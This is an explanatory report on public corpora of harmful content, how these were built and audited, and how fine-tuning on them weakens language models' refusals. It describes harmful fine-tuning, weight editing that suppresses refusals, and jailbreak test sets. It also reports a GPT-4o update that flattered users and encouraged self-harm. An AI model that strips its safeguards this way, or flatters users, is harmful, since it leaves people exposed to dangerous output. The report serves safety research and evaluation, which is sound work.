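# Public datasets of harmful content and their effect on the safety behaviour of AI models

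## Safety training and how later training can weaken it

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text written by people. Researchers call such a collection, whether of text or images, a corpus. Many corpora are public, and many of the public ones contain sexual, violent or drug-related material. Sometimes the makers include it deliberately, because developers need examples of abusive text to build a filter for it and dangerous requests to test whether a model refuses them. But anyone who has a model can also train it further on the same material, and the model may then answer requests that it used to refuse.

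To judge a public dataset of harmful content, its maker, the platform that hosts it, companies that train models and regulators need to know how a model learns to refuse requests.

### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. Developers first gather text from across the internet and clean it, often filtering out some of the harmful content. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers (or "parameters") that determine its output for a given input. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information about the world and can continue almost any text plausibly,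 but it has no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

Safety behaviour is a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or redirect them. It comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning also has many uses unrelated to safety; a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. For safety training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests followed by refusals, or has people judge the model's answers and rewards the kind they prefer, or does both.

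*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the mild example of someone asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses to help with another person's network but offers help in case the user has lost access to their own. A different model complies, replying "Sure!" and beginning to list steps. A base model could produce either response. Safety training makes the refusal much more likely without deleting whatever the model learned about routers during pretraining.

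A model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it does, and any later training changes those weights. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training a "delicate veil" over what the model absorbed earlier, though the metaphor is exaggerated. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on harmful material that weakens safety behaviour, whether or not anyone intended that result. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless material and can also weaken safety behaviour, though to a lesser extent, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported.

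### Who controls the data

Much then depends on who can do the further training. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares such a model to a helper that you take home and use however you like. Whoever downloads the model chooses the training data and runs the training, and the original developer sees none of it. They can also suppress refusals without any training through weight editing, which changes the parameters directly.

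Developers often surround a model with separate filters that block harmful requests and answers. These offer little protection once the weights are public, because users can easily switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The developer also cannot take the model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting platform can delete its copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

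More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that open models help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. CBS News reported a case that fits this argument. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used open-weight models for part of its investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, because the safeguards on leading closed models had mistaken its work for an attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. The dispute also bears on data, because the freedom to retrain models is what allows a harmful dataset to affect them.

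The other way to fine-tune a model is through a company's service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that the customer uploads example prompts with the outputs they want, and OpenAI uses these to update the weights. The customer gets a model that more reliably produces the "desired style and content", but the weights never leave the company. According to Huang and colleagues, customers choose the data, while the provider alone controls the training and can filter or modify what customers upload.

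Some customers upload harmful material deliberately, but Huang and colleagues think it is more common for customers to do so by accident, having collected data from their own business without inspecting it. The provider could repeat the safety training after every customer's job but usually does not, because this costs too much and may undo the customisation that the customer paid for. Screening the upload is therefore an obvious way to intervene, though a crude one, at least for the customer. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the service rejected a file as unsafe although, by the user's own account, its content was entirely within the rules. One complaint is little evidence of how often screening makes errors, but it shows that a host can stop a job before training begins.

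This route is becoming less available. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice that a customer copied into another forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft told its cloud customers that they could keep fine-tuning two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, until at least the end of September 2026. If other providers follow OpenAI, a larger share of fine-tuning will happen on open-weight models, which users can train on any dataset without going through a provider.

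### Knowledge, willingness and style

The claim that a corpus "makes a model harmful" can refer to any of three changes. The corpus may change how accurate the model is when it answers a question, such as how routers work. It may also change whether the model answers or refuses, or the style of its output.

Suppose three people start with copies of one small model that is unreliable about networks and refuses the Wi-Fi question. Anna fine-tunes her copy on a networking textbook. It now gets the facts about routers right, but it still refuses. Ben fine-tunes his on a corpus in which an assistant answers many kinds of improper questions, none of them about networks. His copy readily answers the Wi-Fi question, but the steps it gives don't work. Carla fine-tunes hers on thrillers about hackers, and it writes in short, menacing sentences, quite possibly while still refusing. Real cases are less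 tidy, and Anna's textbook might also weaken the refusals a little. But knowledge, willingness to answer and style can change separately, and a test that looks for only one of these changes will miss the others.

OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on one biology test because it refused to comply, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The score reflected the model's unwillingness to answer and would be badly misleading as a measure of its knowledge. For this reason, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a developer assessing an open-weight release should test what a malicious party could feasibly turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release.

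Knowledge and willingness also seem to enter a model at different points. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. In their reading of current research, leaving whole scientific or engineering domains out of the pretraining corpus can give a model durable protection, although results vary with how developers filter the data. Removing toxic text protects less durably against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply. A plausible explanation is that an obliging or abusive manner is easier to put back than a body of technical knowledge.

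The risk from a corpus therefore depends partly on its subject matter. Threats and abusive sexual writing can do harm whether or not they are factually correct, and a model that doesn't refuse needs only a certain style to produce them. Instructions for making a drug are dangerous to the extent that they work. Training on drug-related chatter might make a model discuss synthesis freely without improving its knowledge of chemistry. A smaller and much duller corpus of accurate technical text could be more dangerous.

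### Prompts, completions and documents

Datasets also differ in the kind of text they contain. A harmful prompt asks for something harmful, and a harmful completion is an answer that provides it. A document about a harmful subject, such as a news report on Wi-Fi theft or a page from a manual, is not written in reply to a prompt.

People often use the term "harmful data" for datasets that would teach a model different behaviour. Huang and colleagues assume that a provider defending its models keeps two datasets, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and one pairing harmful questions with harmful answers. The questions could be identical in both, but a model would learn to respond to them differently because the answers differ. A list of harmful prompts alone gives the model no compliant answer to imitate. Some safety datasets do include answers. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which presents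 models for detecting harmful text, describes a test set from BeaverTails with 33,400 pairs of prompts and responses, in which human annotators marked the responses against 14 categories of harm. Another set in the same paper has separate labels for whether a response contains harmful content and whether it refuses.

Mishra and colleagues measured how much the labels for prompts and answers can differ. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. Some 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but an automated judge rated only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers harmful. The judge agreed with two human annotators on more than 90% of the answers they checked. Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

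The contrast between 53% and 3.66% is less dramatic than it looks, because in two of the four source datasets "malicious" means a prompt injection. This is an attempt to override a model's instructions, and it need not ask for anything harmful. Those two datasets supplied about five-sixths of the malicious labels, by the paper's count. The result is good evidence that a prompt's label poorly predicts how a given model will answer, but weaker evidence that models handle openly harmful requests well.

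In documents, discussion of harm is difficult to tell from promotion of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic. Topical text discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a medical article on suicide prevention does, and toxic text promotes or assists the harm. They estimate that the large web corpora they examined contain 2.1–4.1% toxic text and 3.4–10.6% topical text. On these figures, a filter based on subject alone would probably remove more topical text than toxic text. The figures are approximate because they come from an automated classifier, whose errors cluster on pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them. People also find these pages hard to classify; the two expert annotators had to discuss their disagreements and refine their guidelines.

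The form of a corpus can also change. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers turned web pages they had classed as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a user's request and explains why. Anyone assessing a corpus therefore has to consider both what it contains now and what others could make from it with modest effort.

### The question

How much, then, does the public availability of such data matter to whether models stay safe, and what should be done about it?

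Marginal risk is the most useful concept for judging whether to release another dataset of harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for the extent to which releasing a model increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and it applies fairly well to data too. Another public dataset may add little risk if models already picked up the relevant knowledge in pretraining and people can write their own examples or remove refusals without any examples. It adds more if it contains knowledge that models lack, or if it saves people work that would otherwise have put them off. Withholding the data, however, would hurt everyone who uses it to build filters and tests. Gated access (release only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or get approval) could reduce that loss but would not remove it. The report also warns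 that each model release may look acceptable by itself while the small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and the same applies to datasets.

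## Which public corpora contain sexual, violent and drug-related material, and how they were made

The marginal risk of a new dataset depends on what is already public, so judging it requires an inventory of existing corpora. People make public corpora with harmful content in two ways. Some copy text from websites, chat services or forums, which includes some harmful material. Others deliberately collect or write harmful text, usually to test a model or train a filter. The copied corpora are enormous and mostly harmless, while the purpose-built ones are far smaller but can consist mostly of harmful requests.

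### Web crawls

Much of the text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that it supplied more than 80% of the tokens (short pieces of text that a model processes) in the dataset used to train GPT-3. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves whatever each server sends back. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that two weeks of crawling collected 2.14 billion pages, which take up 360 tebibytes (roughly 400 terabytes) uncompressed. Anyone can download the archive, and a compressed plain-text version takes up less than 6 tebibytes. About 45% of the text is English and 5% is Chinese, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token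 Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

Developers usually clean this material before they train on it. They separate the languages, drop pages that look like junk, apply blocklists and delete duplicates. For C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), researchers at Google kept about 750 gigabytes of English text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they filtered it with blocklists of domains and toxic keywords. The result leans heavily towards Wikipedia articles, patents and American news. Because a keyword filter checks only for particular words, it will remove some sex education along with the pornography and keep cruel pages written in polite language.

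FineWeb is newer and much larger. It draws on Common Crawl's monthly crawls up to June 2025, and two of those crawls alone contribute more than 443 million documents, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Its multilingual relative, FineWeb2, and Dolma, another open web corpus, both have licences that let anyone use the text if they credit the source. Both also contain explicit material. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found several pockets of adult spam in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. FineWeb2's makers flag pages that match a profanity list but leave some of them in. Such labels can help developers remove explicit pages, but they can also help people find them. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which labels the storytelling in Dolma passages, warns that its labels might make violent or explicit passages easier to retrieve.

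A page in Common Crawl may still be filtered out of a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025. The researchers searched the FineWeb versions of two crawls that together contained 36 of those pages and found one, about what they expected, since their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of the maze. But when they ran deliberately faulty code through another corpus's filters, 93.6% of it passed. Such filters test how a text looks, so they would presumably also pass a fluent, well-organised page of harmful advice.

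Corpora carefully selected by hand can also contain harmful material. BabyLM is a competition to train small models on at most 100 million words, and its organisers meant their corpus to suit a child. Other researchers found racist and sexualised sentences in it, and a higher share of toxic text than in the corpora used to train larger models such as BERT. The organisers released a cleaned version for 2026, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Common Crawl also supplied the image links for LAION-5B, which its makers took offline in 2023 after researchers found links to child sexual abuse images.

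### What three million web pages contained

The most detailed figures for English web text come from an audit by Mendu and colleagues that separated topical from toxic pages. They took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and used GPT-4o with written instructions to classify every page under five categories of harm. The table gives the results as percentages of the pages sampled from each corpus.

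| Category | Common Crawl: toxic | Common Crawl: topical | C4: toxic | C4: topical | FineWeb: toxic | FineWeb: topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
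| All pages | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 10.6 |

In Common Crawl, 4.1% of the pages were classified as toxic, compared with 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. Sexual pages make up 2.2% of Common Crawl, and pages on illegal activities make up 0.82%. The percentages for the toxic categories add up to slightly more than the totals because a page can fall under several categories.

Keyword filtering seems to have worked mainly on sexual content, which is much less common in C4 and FineWeb than in the raw crawl. What remains is also milder. Explicit pornography makes up 78% of Common Crawl's toxic material (apparently counting only the sexual pages, which are half of the total), while about half of what is left in the filtered corpora is material such as racy descriptions of people. No other category is much lower in both filtered corpora. Self-inflicted harm falls from 0.9% in the raw crawl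 to 0.4% in C4 but rises to 1.6% in FineWeb. This category consists mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, which people can write about without using obscene words.

FineWeb's filters remove a great many shopping pages, which raises the percentage of everything that stays, including news, health and law. The share of toxic material can rise for the same reason, so a rise doesn't mean that the filters failed. The audit also compared separate samples, so it can't show what happened to any particular page during cleaning.

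Violence and hate share a single category. Toxic pages in this category make up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of each of the other two corpora. Topical pages outnumber toxic ones by six to one in Common Crawl and by nearly twelve to one in FineWeb. These figures don't show how much violent material the corpora contain, because the category's definition of toxic text covers racial hatred, endorsement of terrorism and targeted harassment, and a gory murder story would not clearly count.

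Drugs are even harder to isolate because the scheme has no category for them, so the audit provides almost no baseline for judging a drug-related corpus. A guide to buying drugs on a hidden marketplace counts as illegal activity, while instructions for abusing a substance count as self-inflicted harm. Mendu and colleagues report that dieting and suicidal thoughts make up 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, which leaves less than a tenth for drug use and everything else. Among the pages on illegal activities, they report shares for hacking (33%) and smuggling (47%) but don't say how much of the smuggling concerns drugs.

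Estimates of harmful content depend heavily on definitions, as an older audit shows. In 2021 Luccioni and Viviano analysed 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release and found hate speech on 2–6% of pages and sexually explicit content on about 2%, as Altemir Marinas and colleagues report. The sexual figure agrees with the newer one. The hate speech figure is at least ten times the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues give for toxic hate and violence together, and is still higher when their topical pages are added. They say that the earlier audit relied on keywords, which do not separate hateful pages from pages about hatred. The web may also have changed, but a tenfold change seems unlikely.

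### From flagged pages to toxic pages

These percentages count the pages that a classifier flagged, and the classifier flags some non-toxic pages and misses some toxic ones. Mendu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.87, meaning that 87% of the flagged pages were toxic, and a recall of 0.79, meaning that the classifier flagged 79% of the toxic pages.

Suppose someone wants to know how many toxic pages there are in a million pages of Common Crawl. The classifier flags 4.1% of them, or 41,000. If its precision is 0.87, then 35,670 of the flagged pages are toxic and the other 5,330 are false alarms. But the 35,670 are only 79% of the toxic pages in the sample, because the classifier misses the rest. The total is then:

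$$\frac{41{,}000 \times 0.87}{0.79} \approx 45{,}000$$

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate is unreliable because both rates come from a test on 491 pages that the researchers selected. They started with a million random pages and used a deliberately broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might relate to harm. From these they sampled pages on every topic, added some unrelated ones for variety, and had two experts label them all. The experts gave 167 toxic labels. If each label belongs to a different page, about a third of the test set was toxic, compared with perhaps one in twenty-five pages on the web.

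The difference matters a great deal for precision. In the test set, a recall of 0.79 means that the classifier caught about 132 of the 167 toxic pages, and a precision of 0.87 then implies about 20 false alarms among the other 324 pages, or 6%. Now apply that 6% to the roughly 955,000 harmless pages in our million. They alone would produce about 58,000 false alarms, which is more than the 41,000 pages that the classifier flagged altogether! So the rate from the test cannot hold for the web at large. (If some pages carry two toxic labels, the rate is lower, but it would still produce tens of thousands of false alarms.)

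This is not very surprising, because an ordinary page, such as one selling curtains, is much easier to clear than a history of race riots, and the test set contained few ordinary pages. But nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on ordinary pages, and the estimated number of toxic pages depends on it. The estimate of 45,000 holds only if the rate is about 0.6%. At 1%, with the same recall, the million pages would contain about 40,000 toxic ones, and at 3% fewer than 15,000.

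The recall figure also has problems. The test set was unlikely to include toxic pages that the broad prompt had overlooked, so the test could hardly count them as missed. The researchers also repeatedly revised their classification prompt to improve its performance on the test pages, which probably inflates both precision and recall. On a different test set of 1,680 short texts published by OpenAI, the prompt had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91. Those rates would give about 32,000 toxic pages instead of 45,000. Short texts are no better a guide to performance on web pages, but the gap shows that the estimate is very uncertain.

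An assessor who needs a firm number can have people label two random samples, one of flagged pages and one of unflagged pages. Most of the labelling would go into the unflagged sample, because by the estimate above only about 1% of those pages are toxic, so a few thousand labels would find only a few dozen cases.

Sampling can also miss harmful material that is rare but clustered in a few places. Altemir Marinas and colleagues therefore built a search index of whole corpora, including about 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. Most searches take a fraction of a second, but matching words does not reliably find harmful pages. The best matches for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your face" included a translation page, a parody encyclopedia and a coffee mug for sale. In an English corpus, the top result for the claim that vaccines cause autism was a parenting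 site explaining that they don't.

### Drug advice and the limits of topic

Harm-reduction advice about drugs is a good test of any scheme for sorting text, because it names illegal drugs, assumes the reader will use them and gives practical instructions. It might share half its vocabulary with a dealer's advertisement. Health workers write it for people who already use drugs and may not stop. In a typical leaflet, they advise readers not to use alone and not to combine opioids with alcohol or sedatives, because the mixture can stop their breathing. They also recommend keeping naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, within reach of a friend.

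Mendu and colleagues classify rehabilitation resources as topical and instructional content for substance abuse as toxic. The leaflet fits neither category well. It gives instructions and doesn't ask anyone to stop using drugs, but it is meant to reduce deaths and is likely to do so, so most readers would surely place it with the topical text. The same sentences can also take on a different meaning elsewhere, as when a clinic's warning about strong doses appears on a seller's page that recommends those doses as good value.

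Classifying text about drugs requires asking whom it addresses and what it helps them do. Corpus makers who classify by topic alone will make consequential mistakes. A filter meant to remove everything about drugs will remove nurses' advice, and the text it misses may well come from dealers and boastful users. If a corpus labels every drug question as harmful and pairs it with a refusal, a model trained on it may refuse to tell a frightened person whether the two substances their friend has taken are dangerous together.

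Labelling by intent helps, though it is far from exact. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for safety training, into innocuous, harmful and "dual use", a middle category where a harm-reduction question would presumably go. The researchers checked 100 prompts by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's label on 78. That is tolerable for their purpose, choosing a few hundred clearly harmful test questions, but it would be a poor basis for deciding what to delete from a corpus of millions.

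### Chinese web text

Mendu and colleagues looked only at English. For Chinese, Zhang and colleagues report that 68.72% of the February 2026 Common Crawl snapshot is adult content. This figure shouldn't be compared with the 2.2% above, because they counted tokens rather than pages. They used a program to find the most frequent strings of characters in a sample of the text, then had a model classify these strings with the help of web searches. The percentages also cover only strings of at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two, so normal prose contributes little to the count, while a spam page that repeats a long slogan many times contributes a lot.

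The figures are still useful for comparing Chinese corpora. Unwanted material, including gambling advertisements and broken phrases, makes up between 0.50% and 83.38% in total of each of the 11 open corpora in the study. Adult content makes up 76.10% of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a lightly filtered multilingual corpus. It makes up only 0.31% of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, but gambling accounts for 23.17%. The five corpora with less than 1% unwanted material all come from makers who collected Chinese text specifically, chose trusted sources or filtered for quality, so cleaning evidently removes most of this spam.

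The proportions also vary from year to year. Adult content in the Chinese crawl was 24.73% in 2021, rose above 50% for two years, fell to 28.01% in 2024 and then rose to the 2026 figure. The vocabulary changes too, perhaps because sites reappear under new names after the authorities block them. About 96% of the unwanted strings occurred in only one of the 11 corpora. A blocklist that works well on one corpus this year may therefore filter little from another, and an audit of a web corpus goes out of date rather quickly.

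### Conversation logs and research archives

People also reveal a lot in conversations with chatbots. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, which researchers collected in 2023 through a free website where visitors could try the models. The site's terms of use allowed publication, and the researchers ask anyone who downloads the corpus to accept a licence agreement. For WildChat, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere offered free access to ChatGPT to users who agreed to let their conversations be collected and shared. They openly released about a million conversations, leaving out those that moderation tools had flagged as toxic, and kept the full version for people who apply for it.

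Both corpora exist so that researchers can study what people really ask. Since the services were free and required no account, some visitors used them for sexual stories or tried to get the models to break their rules. The logs therefore contain harmful requests in users' own words, along with the models' replies, which range from refusal to full compliance. Users can agree to publish their own words, but not on behalf of the people they write about, such as a former girlfriend.

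Researchers and volunteers archive forums and drug markets without asking for consent. Criminologists, public health researchers and police want to know what people sell, what they charge and what goes wrong. The sites tend to disappear suddenly, so archivists crawl them while they are still online. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, and others saved dozens of darknet markets (sites that people reach through anonymising software) between 2013 and 2015, and anyone can download the result. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected tens of millions of posts from underground forums, but shares them only with researchers who sign a legal agreement.

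Such an archive consists mostly of mundane product listings, reviews and disputes about late parcels, along with some technical material and harm-reduction advice between users. Restricting access to an archive does not keep the subject entirely out of open corpora. Mendu and colleagues' example of toxic text on illegal activities is a guide to buying drugs on the dark web, taken from an ordinary public website.

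### Datasets made for safety work

Toxicity datasets draw most directly on web text. RealToxicityPrompts (2020) contains the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each scored by Perspective, an automated service that rates how abusive a text is. A model completes the sentences, and the researcher measures how often the completions are toxic. Mendu and colleagues object that the dataset covers little besides hate and sex and that Perspective is easy to mislead, so they made a similar test with 10,376 snippets from their own five categories. On this test, base models produced toxic text in 26.7% of cases, and in 76% when the beginning was already toxic.

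Developers use moderation datasets to train the filters around a model. Nvidia built Aegis, a typical example, by taking human-written prompts from existing collections of attacks on models and having annotators label the resulting exchanges by type of harm. *GSPR* (2025) reports that the first version had 26,000 labelled interactions. The second has 33,416 and a licence that permits any use with credit, according to *ai safety datasets*, documentation from Mindgard, a security company that uses the dataset.

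Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful responses from its models in conversation, and in 2022 it published nearly 39,000 of these conversations under the permissive MIT licence. Because the workers and the models each wrote part of the text, how harmful a conversation is depends on how inventive the worker was and whether the model produced what the worker was after. Many of the attacks failed, and those transcripts show polite refusals.

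Preference datasets add human judgments about which answers are better, so that developers can train a model to favour those answers. The best-known safety example is BeaverTails, with more than 330,000 pairs of questions and answers. It began with adversarial prompts, and annotators reviewed the answers in two stages. It also contains plenty of harmless material. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes its test set as a mixture of benign and malicious prompts, and mentions a separate set of 700 unsafe prompts for evaluation. BeaverTails' licence forbids commercial use, according to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026).

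Because this labour is expensive, dataset makers increasingly let a model write the text. They give it a list of topics or a company's rules, ask for a large number of examples and then filter the output. A model wrote HarmEval's 550 unsafe prompts from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. WildGuardMix is a larger set for training filters. *GSPR* reports that 87% of its 86,759 training items are synthetic and 11% come from real conversations. Synthetic prompts spare annotators some unpleasant reading, but they may be tidier than what malicious people actually ask.

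*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the best overview of these collections. It covers 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) listed 149 as of April 4, 2025. The number must be much higher now, since researchers published 59 such datasets in 2024 alone.

Not all of these are datasets of harmful content. In the review, 33 measure social bias and 23 concern moral values or opinions, so they contain little that is sexual, violent or about drugs. Another 53 cover several safety problems at once, and 25 deal with a single one, such as dangerous medical advice or a tendency to flatter the user. The remaining 10 have special purposes such as moderation. Most of the collections (112) are meant only for testing models, and just six consist of good examples made for training.

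The datasets' form follows from this use. Some 88 contain open questions or instructions, and 24 contain multiple-choice questions. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, also finds that most of the major datasets have questions without answers. A dataset's size is a poor guide to its risk. The smallest in the review has 40 prompts, written by hand to elicit hate speech. The largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program generated from the World Values Survey, and it would be hard to use for harm.

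About half of the datasets were written by hand, usually by the researchers themselves. For 26 datasets, people wrote templates and a program filled in the blanks. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 were written entirely by language models. Very few datasets come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, which makes the conversation logs valuable even though they are untidy. English is the dominant language here too, and 113 datasets use no other.

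Most of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review have permissive licences. The MIT licence covers 58, the similar Apache licence covers 23, and Creative Commons licences that require credit cover 43. Fifteen of the 144 forbid commercial use, and 15 state no licence. The review included only datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, so it can't show how often makers restrict access.

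The licence on a dataset may also be wrong for part of its contents. Of the datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025), which catalogues 129 collections of prompts for all purposes, records the licences that publishers declared and notes that the original terms still apply to reused material. For example, Röttger lists SG-Bench, a set of 1,442 malicious prompts, under the GPL, which permits commercial use, and names BeaverTails as one of the set's sources. Unless the makers of SG-Bench obtained permission, a company that relied on their licence could unknowingly breach the terms of BeaverTails. A platform or developer has to trace the entries back to their original collections, which is also the only way to find out how much of a "new" dataset was already public.

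## Measuring what harmful training data does to a model's refusals

Researchers measure how a corpus changes a model by fine-tuning a copy of the model on it and comparing the copy's answers with the original's. Even a complete inventory of the corpus can't show this effect. Dataset makers, platforms and regulators will rarely run such tests themselves, so they depend on published measurements, which differ greatly in quality.

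### Three versions of one model

To illustrate the basic design with invented numbers, suppose researchers want to know how a corpus of drug-related conversations affects a model's refusals. They put the same 300 harmful requests to the original model, a copy fine-tuned on harmless conversations, and a copy fine-tuned on the corpus.

| Version of the model (invented figures) | Harmful answers to 300 requests | Rate |
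|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless conversations | 24 | 8% |
| Fine-tuned on the corpus | 210 | 70% |

Fine-tuning on the corpus raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 70%. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations also raised it, from 2% to 8%, so about 6 of the 68 percentage points would probably have appeared whatever the training data. The researchers can attribute the remaining 62 points to the corpus.

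Researchers have to test the original model as well as its fine-tuned copies. Otherwise, they would blame fine-tuning for harmful answers that the original model also gave. They also have to test the original and the copies under the same conditions. The wording of the system prompt, a standing instruction that many models receive before the user's request, can change the results. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% of the same 330 requests, depending on which of three system prompts it had.

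Researchers compare the model trained on the harmful corpus with a copy trained on harmless data so that they don't blame the corpus for the general effects of fine-tuning. Ideally, the harmless conversations match the corpus in number, length and form. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, point out that if one dataset is larger, the model trained on it may go through more training, and researchers then can't tell whether the content or the amount of training made the difference. They cut one of their two harmless datasets to 14,624 examples to match the other.

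The result depends a lot on which harmless data is used for comparison. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model (Meta's open-weight family) on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, and it became much more willing to answer harmful requests. When they kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself, it became only slightly more willing than the original. Researchers who compare a corpus with harmless data that barely changes the model will attribute almost the whole rise to the corpus. The 62 points in the example are therefore the corpus's extra effect relative to one particular harmless dataset, and careful researchers will try more than one.

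The number of requests limits how precise the answer can be. If the 300 requests are a random sample of the harmful things people might ask, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between the two fine-tuned copies is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{300}+\frac{0.08\times 0.92}{300}}\approx 0.06$$

The corpus effect is then 62 points, give or take 6. Some published tests use far fewer requests. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) used ten to compare ways of protecting models, and reports that a refusal rate of 50% on ten requests is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%.

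### Choosing the requests

A large set of requests can still be a poor test. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found flaws in the sets that researchers used to test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In one popular set, 24 of the 520 requests asked for instructions to make a bomb, so a model that had learned to refuse this one thing would have looked safer than it was. Some requests were impossible to answer, such as one that asked whether the user's symptoms meant cancer but didn't list any. Others were requests a model might reasonably help with, including one about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places.

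For their own set, Souly and colleagues kept 313 requests that leading models refused and that had answers a reader could check. The requests fall into six categories with at least 50 in each, including violence, sexual content, and illegal goods and services. Drugs have no separate category, so someone judging a drug-related corpus would have to look at individual requests or add more.

Results by category are useful because training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. The damage can also be uneven, which an average would hide. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* covered 11 categories, and after fine-tuning on harmless data, safety consistently declined more in some of them, including fraud, than in others.

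The researchers must also keep the test requests out of the training data. A model that has already seen a request with an answer may just repeat that answer, which makes the test a poor measure of how it treats new requests. Overlap is a real risk because makers of safety datasets often borrow entries from each other. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) checked public safety data against seven public sources of test prompts for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they found some prompts in both and dropped them.

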